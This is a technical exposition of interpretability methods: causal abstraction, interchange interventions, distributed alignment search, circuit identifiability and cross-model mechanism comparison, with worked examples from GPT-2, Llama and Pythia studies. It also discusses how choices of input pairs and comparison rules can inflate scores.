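Causal abstraction treats the network and the described mechanism as two causal models of the same computation. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. The network's variables are its activations, and the mechanism's variables are the quantities it names, such as a running total. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its rule.

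Two functions connect the models. The *alignment map* τ translates network activations into values of the mechanism's variables, and ω translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the mechanism. The mechanism is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every input x and every intervention i that ω can translate,

τ(N(x, i)) = M(x, ω(i))

N(x, i) stands for all the values in the network when it runs on x under intervention i, and M(x, ω(i)) stands for all the values in the mechanism under the translated intervention. Intervening on the network and then translating its values (the left side) must give the same result as translating the intervention and then applying it to the mechanism (the right side).

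*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives this definition in a more general form. For the kind of abstraction most useful for networks, it also requires each variable of the mechanism to have its own group of activations, with no overlap between groups. A variable's value may depend only on the activations in its group. Activations that belong to no group have no counterpart in the mechanism.

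### Interchange interventions

The definition leaves open which interventions to test. If a researcher writes an arbitrary number into a neuron, the mechanism may have no corresponding value. An *interchange intervention* avoids this by using a value that the network itself produces. It is activation patching from a run on a source input into a run on a base input, but with a mechanism that predicts the exact output for every pair of inputs. (The base input has nothing to do with the base of an analogy.)

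*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a network that adds three digits, a + b + c. The hypothesis is that the network first computes a + b at a location L and then adds c. Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). When the activation at L in the base run is replaced with the one from the source run, L should hold 4 + 5 = 9, and the network should add the 3 from the base input and output 12.

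*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted output:

IIA = (1/|D|) Σ 1[N(b, L←s) = M(b, V←s)]

The sum runs over the pairs in D, each with a base input b and a source input s. N(b, L←s) is the network's output on b after we set location L to the value it has on s. M(b, V←s) is the mechanism's output on b after we set its variable V, here a + b, to the value it has on s. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. If the base and source inputs are the same in every pair, IIA is the network's ordinary accuracy at matching the mechanism.

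Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) compares only the outputs, so it is less strict than the definition of causal abstraction, which compares all the variables. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for every variable indicates that every possible intervention has the same effect in the network as in the mechanism, although a different mechanism might also score perfectly.

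### Choosing the input pairs

With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), the correct prediction of 12 is very weak evidence that L holds a + b, because the output would also be 12 if the network computed b + c first and L held that sum. The swap would then set L to 5 + 6 = 11, and the network would add the 1 from the base input. Source (4, 5, 7) distinguishes the two hypotheses, since the output is still 12 if L holds a + b but 1 + 5 + 7 = 13 if L holds b + c.

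The table shows the output after the swap for several things that L might hold. The base input is always (1, 2, 3), for which the network normally outputs 6.

| What L holds | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 5, 7) | Source (4, 6, 8) | Source (2, 1, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 | 13 | 6 |
| b + c | 12 | 13 | 15 | 11 |
| a + c | 12 | 13 | 14 | 13 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 16 | 18 | 12 |
| Nothing the output depends on | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

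The first source adds 3 to every digit, so it can't separate the three partial sums. The a + b and b + c hypotheses make the same prediction whenever a and c change by the same amount. For randomly chosen digits, this happens in 6.7% of base-source pairs, so a location that holds b + c would score only 6.7% when tested for a + b. If the researcher made every source by adding the same number to every digit of the base, that location would score 100%. The second source separates a + b from the other two sums, but only the third separates b + c from a + c.

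In the last column, a + b is 3 in both inputs, so the swap should leave the output at 6. A location that has no effect on the output passes this test too. If half the pairs in a test set were like this, such a location would score at least 50%.

This inflation is much worse for tasks with few possible answers. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use a task in which the input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs are equal or both are unequal. The mechanism has one variable for whether the first pair is equal and another for the second. If each shape is chosen at random from three, a pair is equal a third of the time, so replacing the first variable's value with that from a random source input should change the answer in only 4/9 of cases. A location with no effect on the network's answer would therefore have an IIA of 56%.

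Researchers shouldn't drop these pairs, because they can reveal that a location holds too much. In the last column, a location that holds the full sum would change the output to 12. It is better to report separate scores for pairs where the output should change and pairs where it shouldn't, along with the score of a location that has no effect.

*Causal scrubbing*, a related test from 2022, relies on swaps that should change nothing. As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe it, the experimenter replaces values inside the proposed circuit with values from other inputs that agree on the relevant variable, such as (2, 1, 9) for a + b, replaces everything outside the circuit with values from random inputs, and measures how much of the network's performance survives. A location with no effect can't pass this test as easily, because scrambling the rest of the network destroys the information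 that the output depends on. But causal scrubbing uses the mechanism only to decide which inputs are equivalent, so it never tests a prediction that the output will change to a particular new value.

### Distributed alignment search

Swapping whole neurons works only if each neuron belongs to a single variable. Suppose two neurons in the adding network both depend on S = a + b and on c:

- n₁ = 0.8S − 0.6c
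- n₂ = 0.6S + 0.8c

The network outputs 0.2n₁ + 1.4n₂, which equals S + c. The neurons have values 0.6 and 4.2 for the base input (1, 2, 3), and 3 and 11 for the source input (4, 5, 7). The hypothesis predicts an output of 12 when S takes its source value and c keeps its base value. Swapping only the first neuron gives 6.48, and swapping only the second gives 15.52. S lies along the direction (0.8, 0.6). Moving the base activations along this direction until S reaches its source value changes them to 5.4 and 7.8, which gives an output of exactly 12.

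*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) looks for such directions automatically. The researcher first picks a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions k. DAS then works as follows:

1. Start with a rotation of the activation space, and take k of the rotated axes as the candidate subspace for the variable.
2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and save both activation vectors.
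3. Rotate both vectors, copy the k chosen coordinates from the source into the base, and rotate back.
4. Let the network finish its run on the base input from the altered vector.
5. Compare its output with the output that the mechanism predicts for this swap, and adjust the rotation to reduce the error.

Training repeats the last four steps over many pairs. It changes only the rotation, while the network's weights stay frozen. If R is a matrix whose k columns span the subspace, the altered vector is

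h = h_b + R(Rᵀh_s − Rᵀh_b)

where h_b and h_s are the base and source vectors. The part of h_b outside the subspace stays the same. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a general version in which an invertible function divides the vector into a subspace for each variable and another for activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

DAS uses the mechanism's predictions as training targets, so it searches for a subspace that fits the hypothesis. The score therefore has to come from pairs not used in training. The choice of pairs also matters, because if every source in both training and testing added a constant to the base, DAS could find b + c and still get a perfect score. Restricting the search to rotations helps because a more flexible map could fit almost any mechanism, but even a rotation can open up a pathway that the network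 doesn't normally use.

Before DAS, researchers mostly swapped whole activations. In 2021, Geiger, Lu and colleagues did this with two networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The network based on BERT, which was 88% accurate, partly shared the causal structure of the logic that had generated the correct answers, while a simpler network with 46% accuracy did not. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, published the same year, adapted the test to train networks to have a chosen causal structure. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced DAS and found a rotation that matched the shapes mechanism to a trained network whose weights did not reveal how it worked. Researchers still had to find k, the size of the subspace, by trial and error until *Interpretability at Scale*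 (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, made it part of the training.

### Adding three numbers in GPT-2 small

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ran the three-number example on a real network in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly. Then, for each layer, they used DAS to test seven hypotheses about what a subspace of the residual stream holds: one of the numbers, the sum of two of them, or the sum of all three.

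Up to layer 4, DAS could find each of the three separate numbers. By layer 11, it could find only the full sum. In between, it was more accurate for a + b than for b + c or a + c, which fits the architecture because the network can use a but not c when it processes b. But even for a + b it was only partly accurate, and the network never clearly switched from separate numbers to a partial sum.

The full-sum hypothesis scored 100% at every layer, including the early ones, where the network had not yet added anything. This hypothesis predicts only that swapping the subspace gives the source's answer, so any subspace that carries all the information needed for the output will pass, whether it holds the total or the three separate numbers. A perfect IIA can therefore mean that the hypothesis predicts very little. Pîslar and colleagues point out that the more structure a hypothesis has, the more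 chances it has to be wrong.

They combine hypotheses, so that the mechanism uses a + b for some inputs and another partial sum for others. Inputs that no hypothesis explains well get the trivial hypothesis. The combination has two scores, the IIA and the number of inputs with a nontrivial hypothesis, and one can usually raise either score by lowering the other. Reporting both is clearly better than reporting the IIA alone.

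### Base-10 addition in Llama

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used DAS to study how Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model, answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They also tested weekdays, the 24-hour clock and ordinary sums. When the number added was at most one full cycle, such as 12 for months, the model answered 82% of month questions, 92% of weekday questions and 97% of hour questions correctly.

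The two main hypotheses were that the model moves around a circle of 12 months, or that it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. The first was plausible because the model represents months in a circle, and small transformers trained on modular addition also use circular representations.

The researchers first looked for the starting month, the number to be added and the answer in the residual stream at the last token by swapping each one between prompts. For example, swapping the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swaps of the starting point and of the number to be added each worked more than 95% of the time in all three cyclic tasks. Just after that MLP, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swaps of the answer worked 100% of the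 time. This is good evidence that the model combines the two inputs in that MLP.

However, none of this distinguishes between the two hypotheses, because if a researcher swaps the answer between two month questions, the output should be February whether the subspace holds "14" or "February". As with sources (4, 5, 6) and (4, 5, 7), the researcher needs a pair for which the predictions differ. Feucht and colleagues got one by swapping between tasks.

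Copying the activations from "6+8=" into a month question tended to make the model answer "February". Copying sums into the three cyclic tasks gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time, and for months the rate was about as high as the model's normal accuracy. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, so if the circular hypothesis were right, their activations should look the same. But when activations were copied from month questions into ordinary sums, the model output different numbers for the two. It gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases and never gave a month. Even for month questions the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the copied activations contained the correct sum 63% of the time.

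These results are stronger evidence than the near-perfect scores within each task, because DAS never trained on swaps between tasks. The scores within tasks are also slightly optimistic, since Feucht and colleagues picked the subspace size with the best test score. That was usually the largest size they tried, 8 or 16 dimensions, so the true subspace could have more dimensions.

The match isn't perfect. The 60% figure includes cases where the model output 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest the model may never need to represent the hundreds when it works with months.

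They also traced the sum to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer-18 MLP. The neurons form clusters, each of which tracks the sum's position in a cycle of length 2, 5 or 10, for example. Changing these features moved the answers in all the tasks towards the intended sum, but the changes had to be multiplied by 10, so later layers probably depend on other information as well.

### Where a hypothesis holds and where it fails

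An IIA of 78% could mean that a hypothesis is slightly wrong for every input, or exactly right for most inputs and useless for the rest. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) developed a method for telling these cases apart, using a graph whose nodes are inputs that the network answers correctly. Two inputs are connected if swaps between them give the predicted output in both directions. If the hypothesis holds for a whole set of inputs, every pair in the set is connected.

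Finding the largest such set is computationally hard, so Li and colleagues use a greedy search to find a large set in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected. They then train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to the set. If the classifier is accurate, the boundary is unlikely to be an artifact of the inputs they tested.

The simplest example uses GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to compute (p and q) or r, where p, q and r are each true half the time. DAS found a location that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 78%. The method split the inputs by whether "p and q" is true. When it is false, the answer is r, so a location that holds only r looks as though it holds the answer. If p, q and r are independent, such a location would have an IIA of 81%, close to the observed score, so a fairly high IIA can come from a location that holds the wrong variable.

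Li and colleagues concluded from this that the mechanism needed a separate variable for "p and q". They added it, found where the network holds it, and repeated the process to separate p from q. The result also ruled out (p or r) and (q or r), a different calculation that always gives the same answers as (p and q) or r.

In the second example, the language model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct is given ten statements about people filling containers and then answers a question such as who filled a cup. The hypothesis was that the model stores the position of the relevant statement and retrieves the name from there. Only 24% of pairs of inputs were connected. The hypothesis held for the first three statements and the last one, but failed for the six in the middle. A classifier that selected inputs by position alone gave an IIA of 90% within the selected set. A classifier that used features from a sparse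 autoencoder reached 98%, so position alone doesn't fully explain where the hypothesis holds.

The third example shows how splitting the inputs can mislead. Li and colleagues tried to isolate the language spoken in a city from other facts that Llama-3.1-8B stores about the city. The overall IIA was 14.3%, but it was around 98% within each of two groups, English-speaking cities and Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as English, so a location that had no effect would also score well. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace only separates a few major languages, but the high scores within the groups are weak evidence even for that.

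The same applies to the inputs in the first example for which "p and q" is true, because the answer is then always "true". A search for sets in which all swaps succeed tends to find sets in which the swaps change nothing. A researcher should therefore report how large each set is and how many of its swaps should change the output. Li and colleagues add that most of their hypotheses had a single variable, and that large sets may be harder to find when several variables interact.

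### Confidence in the score

IIA is an estimate from a sample of pairs. If the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) gives the number n needed for a margin of error ε with error probability δ:

n ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The bound implies that 738 tests are enough to estimate the score to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. But researchers often look at the results as they come in, stop once the score looks good, or focus on cases where the hypothesis seems to fail, and the bound doesn't cover any of these practices.

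*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses *confidence sequences*, which give a range after each test, with at least a 95% chance that all the ranges contain the true value. The researcher can therefore check the results at any time and stop when the evidence is strong enough. In the simplest version, the margin after 738 tests is about 11 points, compared with 5 when the number of tests is fixed in advance. A second version adapts to how much the results vary. For each possible value of the score, it imagines a gambler who bets against that value, and it rules the value out if the gambler's money grows twentyfold. This version needs far fewer tests when nearly all of them succeed.

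Asiaee draws some of the tests from the original distribution and the rest from wherever failures seem likely, then weights the results to compensate. Suppose a hypothesis fails for a rare type of swap that makes up 1% of the original distribution, and succeeds everywhere else. If the researcher draws 30% of the tests from that type alone and the rest from the original distribution, about 31% of all tests will fail. Weighting each failure by 0.01/0.307, or about 0.033, brings the estimated failure rate back to 1%.

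Asiaee tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The simplified model kept the 256 of 512 units in one layer whose activations varied most. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the simplified model agreed with the original 99% of the time. The adaptive version needed 64 tests to establish that the true agreement rate was at least 90%, while the simple version needed 1,141. Focusing on likely failures raised the number of tests from 64 to 131, so it is more useful for finding failures than for confirming a high score.

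Agreement fell to 69% when each unit had a 50% chance of being swapped, although the network and its simplified model were the same as before. A fidelity score therefore means little without a description of the swaps used to measure it.

If a researcher tests all 144 heads in GPT-2 small and reports the highest score, some of that score is probably luck. Dividing the error probability by 144 corrects for this, but raises the number of tests needed per head for a 5-point margin from 738 to 1,732. Studies that use DAS often try dozens of combinations of layer, position and subspace size, so the same correction should apply to them.

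A narrow margin doesn't show whether the test was a good one. Asiaee also ran GPT-2 small on a corrupted IOI prompt, restored the normal activations of certain heads, and measured how much of the correct behaviour returned. Restoring 13 heads of the IOI circuit recovered 97.2%, and restoring the three name movers alone recovered 96.4%. The name movers write the answer to the output, so restoring them would bring the answer back no matter how the earlier heads had worked it out. Asiaee says the method makes the estimate reliable but can't show that the proposed mechanism is the right one.

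### Comparison with structure mapping

Causal abstraction drops the one-to-one constraint of structure mapping and lets a variable correspond to a group of components. For example, the three name movers could together hold the name to be output, and the researcher would swap all three at once. One head can also correspond to several variables if each has its own subspace, so an induction head could hold both a pointer and a signal that a name repeats.

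Groups can still produce false matches, but interventions can reveal them. For example, the earlier group contained C, which raised the output, and D, which received input from A but had no effect on the output. Swapping the group's activations would probably change the output as predicted, because the group includes C. Swapping A's activations would not change the output, although under the described mechanism it should. Interventions can therefore reveal the false match only if the researcher intervenes on every variable in the mechanism, including the early ones.

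Causal abstraction also doesn't require matching a list of relations, because a relation matters only through the outputs it predicts. This avoids SME's dependence on vocabulary, and extra connections don't count against a mapping if they don't affect the values being tested. Geiger, Lu and colleagues note that in the adding network, the location for a + b may receive input from c and even correlate with it, as long as swapping the value at that location never carries c into the output.

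Swapping cannot distinguish two mechanisms with different wiring if they predict the same outputs for every swap. If it matters whether a head works through keys or values, the mechanism needs a separate variable for where the later head attends, which the researcher can then swap on its own.

SME's score tends to rise as the mechanism gets more detailed, whereas IIA tends to fall. The trivial full-sum hypothesis has a higher IIA than every more interesting hypothesis.

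Swaps can also reveal that a researcher has confused the previous-token heads with the induction heads, which the ablations in Pythia 1B could not do. Suppose the base input is "red dog blue cat red", which the induction circuit should continue with "dog", and the source is "blue fox red hen red", which it should continue with "hen". If the researcher swaps in the induction heads' output from the source, the network should predict "hen", because these heads carry the token to be copied. If the researcher instead swaps in the previous-token heads' output, the fourth position will be marked as coming after "red". The induction heads should then attend to that position and copy "cat" from the base input. A researcher who had confused the two kinds of head would get both predictions wrong.

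## When several mechanisms or circuits fit equally well

Two different mappings can both pass every test a researcher sets. In statistics, a model is *identifiable* if the data can determine a unique value for each of its parameters. The model y = (a + b)x is not identifiable, because a = 1 and b = 4 fit any data as well as a = 2 and b = 3. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* applies the idea to explanations of a network's behaviour. An explanation is identifiable if no conflicting explanation satisfies the same criteria.

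Two explanations of the same behaviour conflict if they are equally detailed but disagree about the algorithm or where the network runs it. A coarser explanation does not conflict with a more detailed one in this sense.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

The study used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Each had two inputs and two small hidden layers, and learned a Boolean function such as XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true.

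The bottom-up search looked for circuits that still gave the right output for every test input when everything else was removed. It then looked for ways to read each neuron in each circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, applied to the neurons that feed it. The top-down search started from a formula for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate values with an IIA of 100%.

In one network with three neurons per hidden layer, the bottom-up search found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 536 readings each and 45,543 in total. The top-down search tried only two formulas and found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each.

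Larger networks had more explanations. Going from two to five neurons per hidden layer increased the median number of readings from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found none. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one reading. Training a network on more functions at once reduced the counts, up to about four functions.

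The explanations differ less than these counts suggest. If ten connections don't affect the output, a circuit can include or omit each one, which gives 1,024 circuits for the same mechanism.

### Two readings of one circuit

The study lists all 24 readings of one circuit from another XOR network of the same size. The first two readings differ only at the output neuron, which receives input from two neurons, here called U and V. U is 1 when the network's two inputs are equal, and V is 1 unless both inputs are 1. The output is "not U" in the first reading and "V and not U" in the second.

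| Input | U | V | not U | V and not U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| none | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both readings are right for every input, because U and V are never both 0 in a normal run. An interchange intervention can create that combination. With (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source, swapping only V should leave the output at 1 under the first reading and change it to 0 under the second. So both readings meet the bottom-up criteria, although an ordinary swap could rule out at least one of them.

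For the same network, the top-down search tried 56 formulas for XOR and found perfect mappings for four. Two of the four are:

- not (A and B), and (A or B)
- not ((A and B) or not (A or B))

The second formula only negates the intermediate values of the first. A neuron that holds "A and B" also holds "not (A and B)", so no swap can distinguish the two formulas. It seems more reasonable to count them as one algorithm. The other two formulas form a similar pair, in which the network works out "A or B" twice. That leaves two algorithms instead of four, so the match is still not unique.

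The location was ambiguous too. For the first formula, either of two neurons could hold "A or B" with a perfect score. A constructed network with three hidden units shows how this can happen:

- P is 1 if at least one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.
- Q is an exact copy of P.
- R is 0, 0.75 or 2 when none, one or both of the inputs are 1.

The output is 1 if P + Q − R is greater than 0.5, which gives XOR. Suppose we hypothesize that P holds "A or B" and R holds whether both inputs are 1. With base (0, 0) and source (0, 1), swapping P gives 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so the output is 1, as predicted. With the base and source reversed, swapping P gives 0 + 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, so the output is 0, as predicted. Every other swap of P alone or R alone also gives the predicted output. But Q is identical to P, so the hypothesis that Q holds "A or B" also has a perfect score.

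Swapping two variables at once shows that both hypotheses are wrong. If P and R both take their values from (0, 0) while the base input is (0, 1), the formula predicts 0, but the network outputs 1 because Q keeps its value from the base input. When P and Q are treated as one group, the group passes every joint swap. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* claims that perfect scores for all variables cover every possible intervention, but this example shows that they cover only swaps that change one variable at a time.

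### Is one explanation enough?

One reply is that an explanation only has to be useful. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* compares the situation to classical mechanics, in which the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. When critics showed that DAS interventions could activate pathways that are dormant in normal runs, defenders of the method similarly answered that the resulting explanations still let researchers predict and control the network.

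This reply works only if the rival explanations give the same predictions about whatever the researcher plans to do. Either reading of the output neuron is good enough for predicting the network's answers to normal inputs, because both give the same predictions there. They give different predictions about what happens when V fails, which matters to anyone who wants to edit or remove V.

Another reply is that stricter criteria would leave fewer candidates. Preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in these experiments, and one extra node is a poor reason to reject a completely different account. Full causal abstraction is more promising, because it requires a researcher to justify leaving components out. Joint swaps are also stricter than single ones. Researchers can also test a circuit on the inputs where its output differs most from the full model's. *Adversarial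 Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) did this for the IOI circuit and two others, and found that the IOI circuit fails systematically on some ordinary inputs.

Stricter scores help only if they are reliable. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found that small changes in how researchers ablate the rest of the model can strongly affect a circuit's score. A high threshold could therefore eliminate the right candidate because of the ablation method.

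Results from such tiny networks may not apply to language models. The study's largest example was a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, with two hidden layers of 128 neurons followed by a few very small layers. The small layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits, and combining any of them with all the earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole network. Larger networks can therefore have many circuits too, but this example doesn't establish that they also have many algorithms that fit.

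### Different circuits for the same copying task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* looked for the same problem in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt had five random words, a sixth word, ten more words, and then the first five again. The model then had to predict the sixth word, which an induction circuit can do.

The experimenters sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training data, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They extracted circuits with ACDC, a program that removes an edge if replacing its value with one from a corrupted prompt barely changes the output. With three extractions per condition, they obtained 75 circuits.

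The circuits for rare and common words looked different. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band shared an average of 38.5% of their combined edges, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. The gap was small but statistically reliable in all five models. Circuits for rare words also tended to be larger in every model except the smallest. A researcher who compared only the graphs might conclude that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

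In the largest model, circuits were nearly as accurate on the other bands (86%) as on their own (88%). But circuits from the two rarer bands were 92% accurate on the two more common ones, whereas circuits from the common bands were only 72% accurate on the rare ones. The study attributes this asymmetry to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which is plausible because the asymmetry mostly reversed in a second task where those circuits were not consistently larger. Still, calling the circuits "interchangeable" is a little strong given the 20-point gap.

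The study also started with the universal core, the edges found in all five conditions, and added edges it describes as specific to one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others, while random edges added only one point. However, in all five models the gain on the edges' own band equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit. This suggests that some of the added edges were shared with other bands, which would make the gains on those bands less surprising.

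The recurring edges are the clearest evidence for one mechanism. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuit. The core also contains the heads one would expect for induction, including all 25 heads with the induction attention pattern in the largest model.

Redundancy can explain why the graphs differ. If information can travel through either X or Y, ACDC can remove X with little effect, but then it has to keep Y. Slightly different measurements in another extraction could reverse that choice. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) adds that a component's measured effect varies a lot from one input to the next. In the largest Pythia model, only 21–27% of the edges found for a band appeared in all three extractions, yet the circuits performed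 about equally well on each other's test prompts. A single extraction therefore can't show which edges the model needs. Keeping only the edges found in most extractions raised accuracy by about five points.

### What edge-level evaluation shows

Many studies evaluate a circuit by component. If a head has one edge in the circuit, they leave all of its outgoing edges intact, including those that the search removed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared this with keeping only the selected edges. For the universal core of the largest model, accuracy was about 97% by component but only 12% by edge. The core depends on edges outside it, so the component-level score overstates how complete it is. A mapping that specifies relations as well as parts needs the edge-level test.

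The experimenters also swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time. This is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because a late enough swap transfers the answer regardless of how the model computed it, as with the full-sum hypothesis in the addition experiment.

A better check used a task with two known mechanisms. The experimenters trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised pairing after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the circuit comparison detected the difference in both structure and function. The method can therefore find specialisation, at least when it is this pronounced. It could still miss differences between token positions, because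 ACDC keeps or removes each edge for all positions at once.

The converse mistake is to assume that shared components mean a shared mechanism. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP layers, and that ablating one task's circuit hurt performance on a second task about as much as ablating the second task's own circuit.

### When the comparison rule decides the verdict

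In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. For example, given proofs of p and q, the model should output the command that combines them into a proof of "p and q".

One study compared an ordinary network with one in which 75% of the weights were fixed at zero. Each network had 8 layers of 128 heads. The study ranked each network's heads by their number of connections in the extracted circuit and compared the two top-ten lists. The overlap was 0.666, which is what one would get if the lists shared eight heads (8 of the 12 distinct heads across both lists).

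But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by their order in its list. If a hundred heads tie for first place in both networks, this rule picks the same ten in each, even if the networks have nothing in common. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, equivalent to sharing about half a head. The abstract of *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* still described the selected heads as stable in July 2026, but the revised version no longer makes that claim.

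Grouping edges by layer and type gave an overlap of 0.163, close to the 0.155 from a random baseline. Two extractions from the same network overlapped by about 0.8, but random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75–0.77 in the sparse network, so even an overlap this high needs to be compared with a baseline.

Unless something in training ties the two networks together, there is no reason to expect head 7 in one to do the same job as head 7 in the other. Matching heads by number can therefore give almost no overlap even when every role has a counterpart, so these results don't show that the two networks prove things differently.

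The choice of circuit also matters. Sheng and Fu extracted a compact core, a wider graph that adds the components that read and route information, and a graph pruned to stay within a limit on the model's error. They ranked three training conditions by circuit size. For each kind of circuit, the ranking stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or separated queries from keys. But the ranking for the pruned graph changed when they tightened the error limit from 0.08 to 0.04. They recommend that studies report the kind of graph extracted, the pruning threshold, the scoring and tie-breaking rules, and a random baseline.

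### Comparing mechanisms without describing them

Sun and Toneva avoid choosing one circuit by asking whether two networks share a mechanism, without having to specify the mechanism. They consider two mechanisms equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can list all those networks, so their algorithm, Congruity, samples some. It starts with networks 1 and 2 and repeats these steps:

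1. Make a variant of each network by changing components that don't affect the behaviour. The variant should have the same mechanism as the original.
2. Check whether network 1's hidden activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of network 2.
3. Do the same for network 2, comparing its variant with network 1.

Sun and Toneva measure how close two networks are by running both on the same inputs and using linear regression to predict each network's activations from the other's. Smaller prediction errors mean the networks are closer.

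If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of rounds in which each network is closer to its own variant, then

congruity = 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|

If the networks have the same mechanism, a network should be no closer to its own variant than to the other network, so each comparison is equally likely to go either way and congruity is near 1. If the mechanisms differ, each network should almost always be closer to its own variant, so congruity is near 0.

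| p₁ | p₂ | Congruity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.3 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.0 |
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 |

The last row shows a weakness of the formula. Suppose network 1's variants are all very similar, while network 2's vary so widely that network 1 is closer to network 2 than network 2's own variants are. Then p₁ is 100% and p₂ is 0%, so congruity is perfect even though the two sets of networks are clearly different. Reporting p₁ and p₂ separately would reveal this.

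### Calibration on networks with known mechanisms

To test whether congruity tracks mechanisms, Sun and Toneva needed networks whose mechanisms they knew. They wrote the algorithms in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Some operations change each position separately, as an MLP layer does. Others select positions by a rule and average their values, as an attention head does. For example, if the values at three positions are 10, 20 and 30 and a position selects the first two, it receives their average, 15.

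A compiler turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer. Compiled networks are unusually tidy, containing only the components the program needs. To get more realistic networks, Sun and Toneva trained new ones so that interventions on them had the same effects as interventions on the compiled network. The new networks had two to six layers and two to eight heads per layer.

The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six algorithms sort the list first. One of these then checks whether odd and even numbers alternate, which fails if any number occurs twice. The other two look for duplicates without sorting. One replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and checks whether any two counts are equal. Sun and Toneva made 100 networks for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate.

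Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The score therefore distinguished the algorithms, but it was also higher when they shared a first step. A middling score is hard to interpret for an unfamiliar pair of networks, because the algorithms in the sorting group all sort first, and in three cases also end with the same check, but differ in between.

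This ground truth is more certain for the compiled networks, which run their programs by construction, than for the variants, which only have to respond to interventions in the same way. More than one algorithm can pass such a test, as the XOR networks show.

### GPT-2 and Pythia

Sun and Toneva then applied congruity to IOI, a task for which earlier studies reported different circuits in GPT-2 and the Pythia models. They made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of heads outside the known circuit with outputs from a sentence with the names swapped, then compared activations on 200 sentences.

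Average congruity was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This is consistent with the earlier circuit studies. Models within a family agreed even when they differed greatly in size. If that agreement is reliable, a researcher could study IOI in Pythia 160M and apply the findings to Pythia 2.8B.

The two exceptions were Pythia 160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia 410M with GPT-2 small, which had higher congruity than the family pattern would predict. Sun and Toneva don't know why, but they suggest that the name mover heads may have similar representations.

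The experiment also can't separate the effect of mechanism from the effect of model family. Models in one family share training data and most design choices, so their activations might be similar even if their mechanisms differed. A stronger test would include two models from different families that use the same circuit, or two from the same family that use different circuits.

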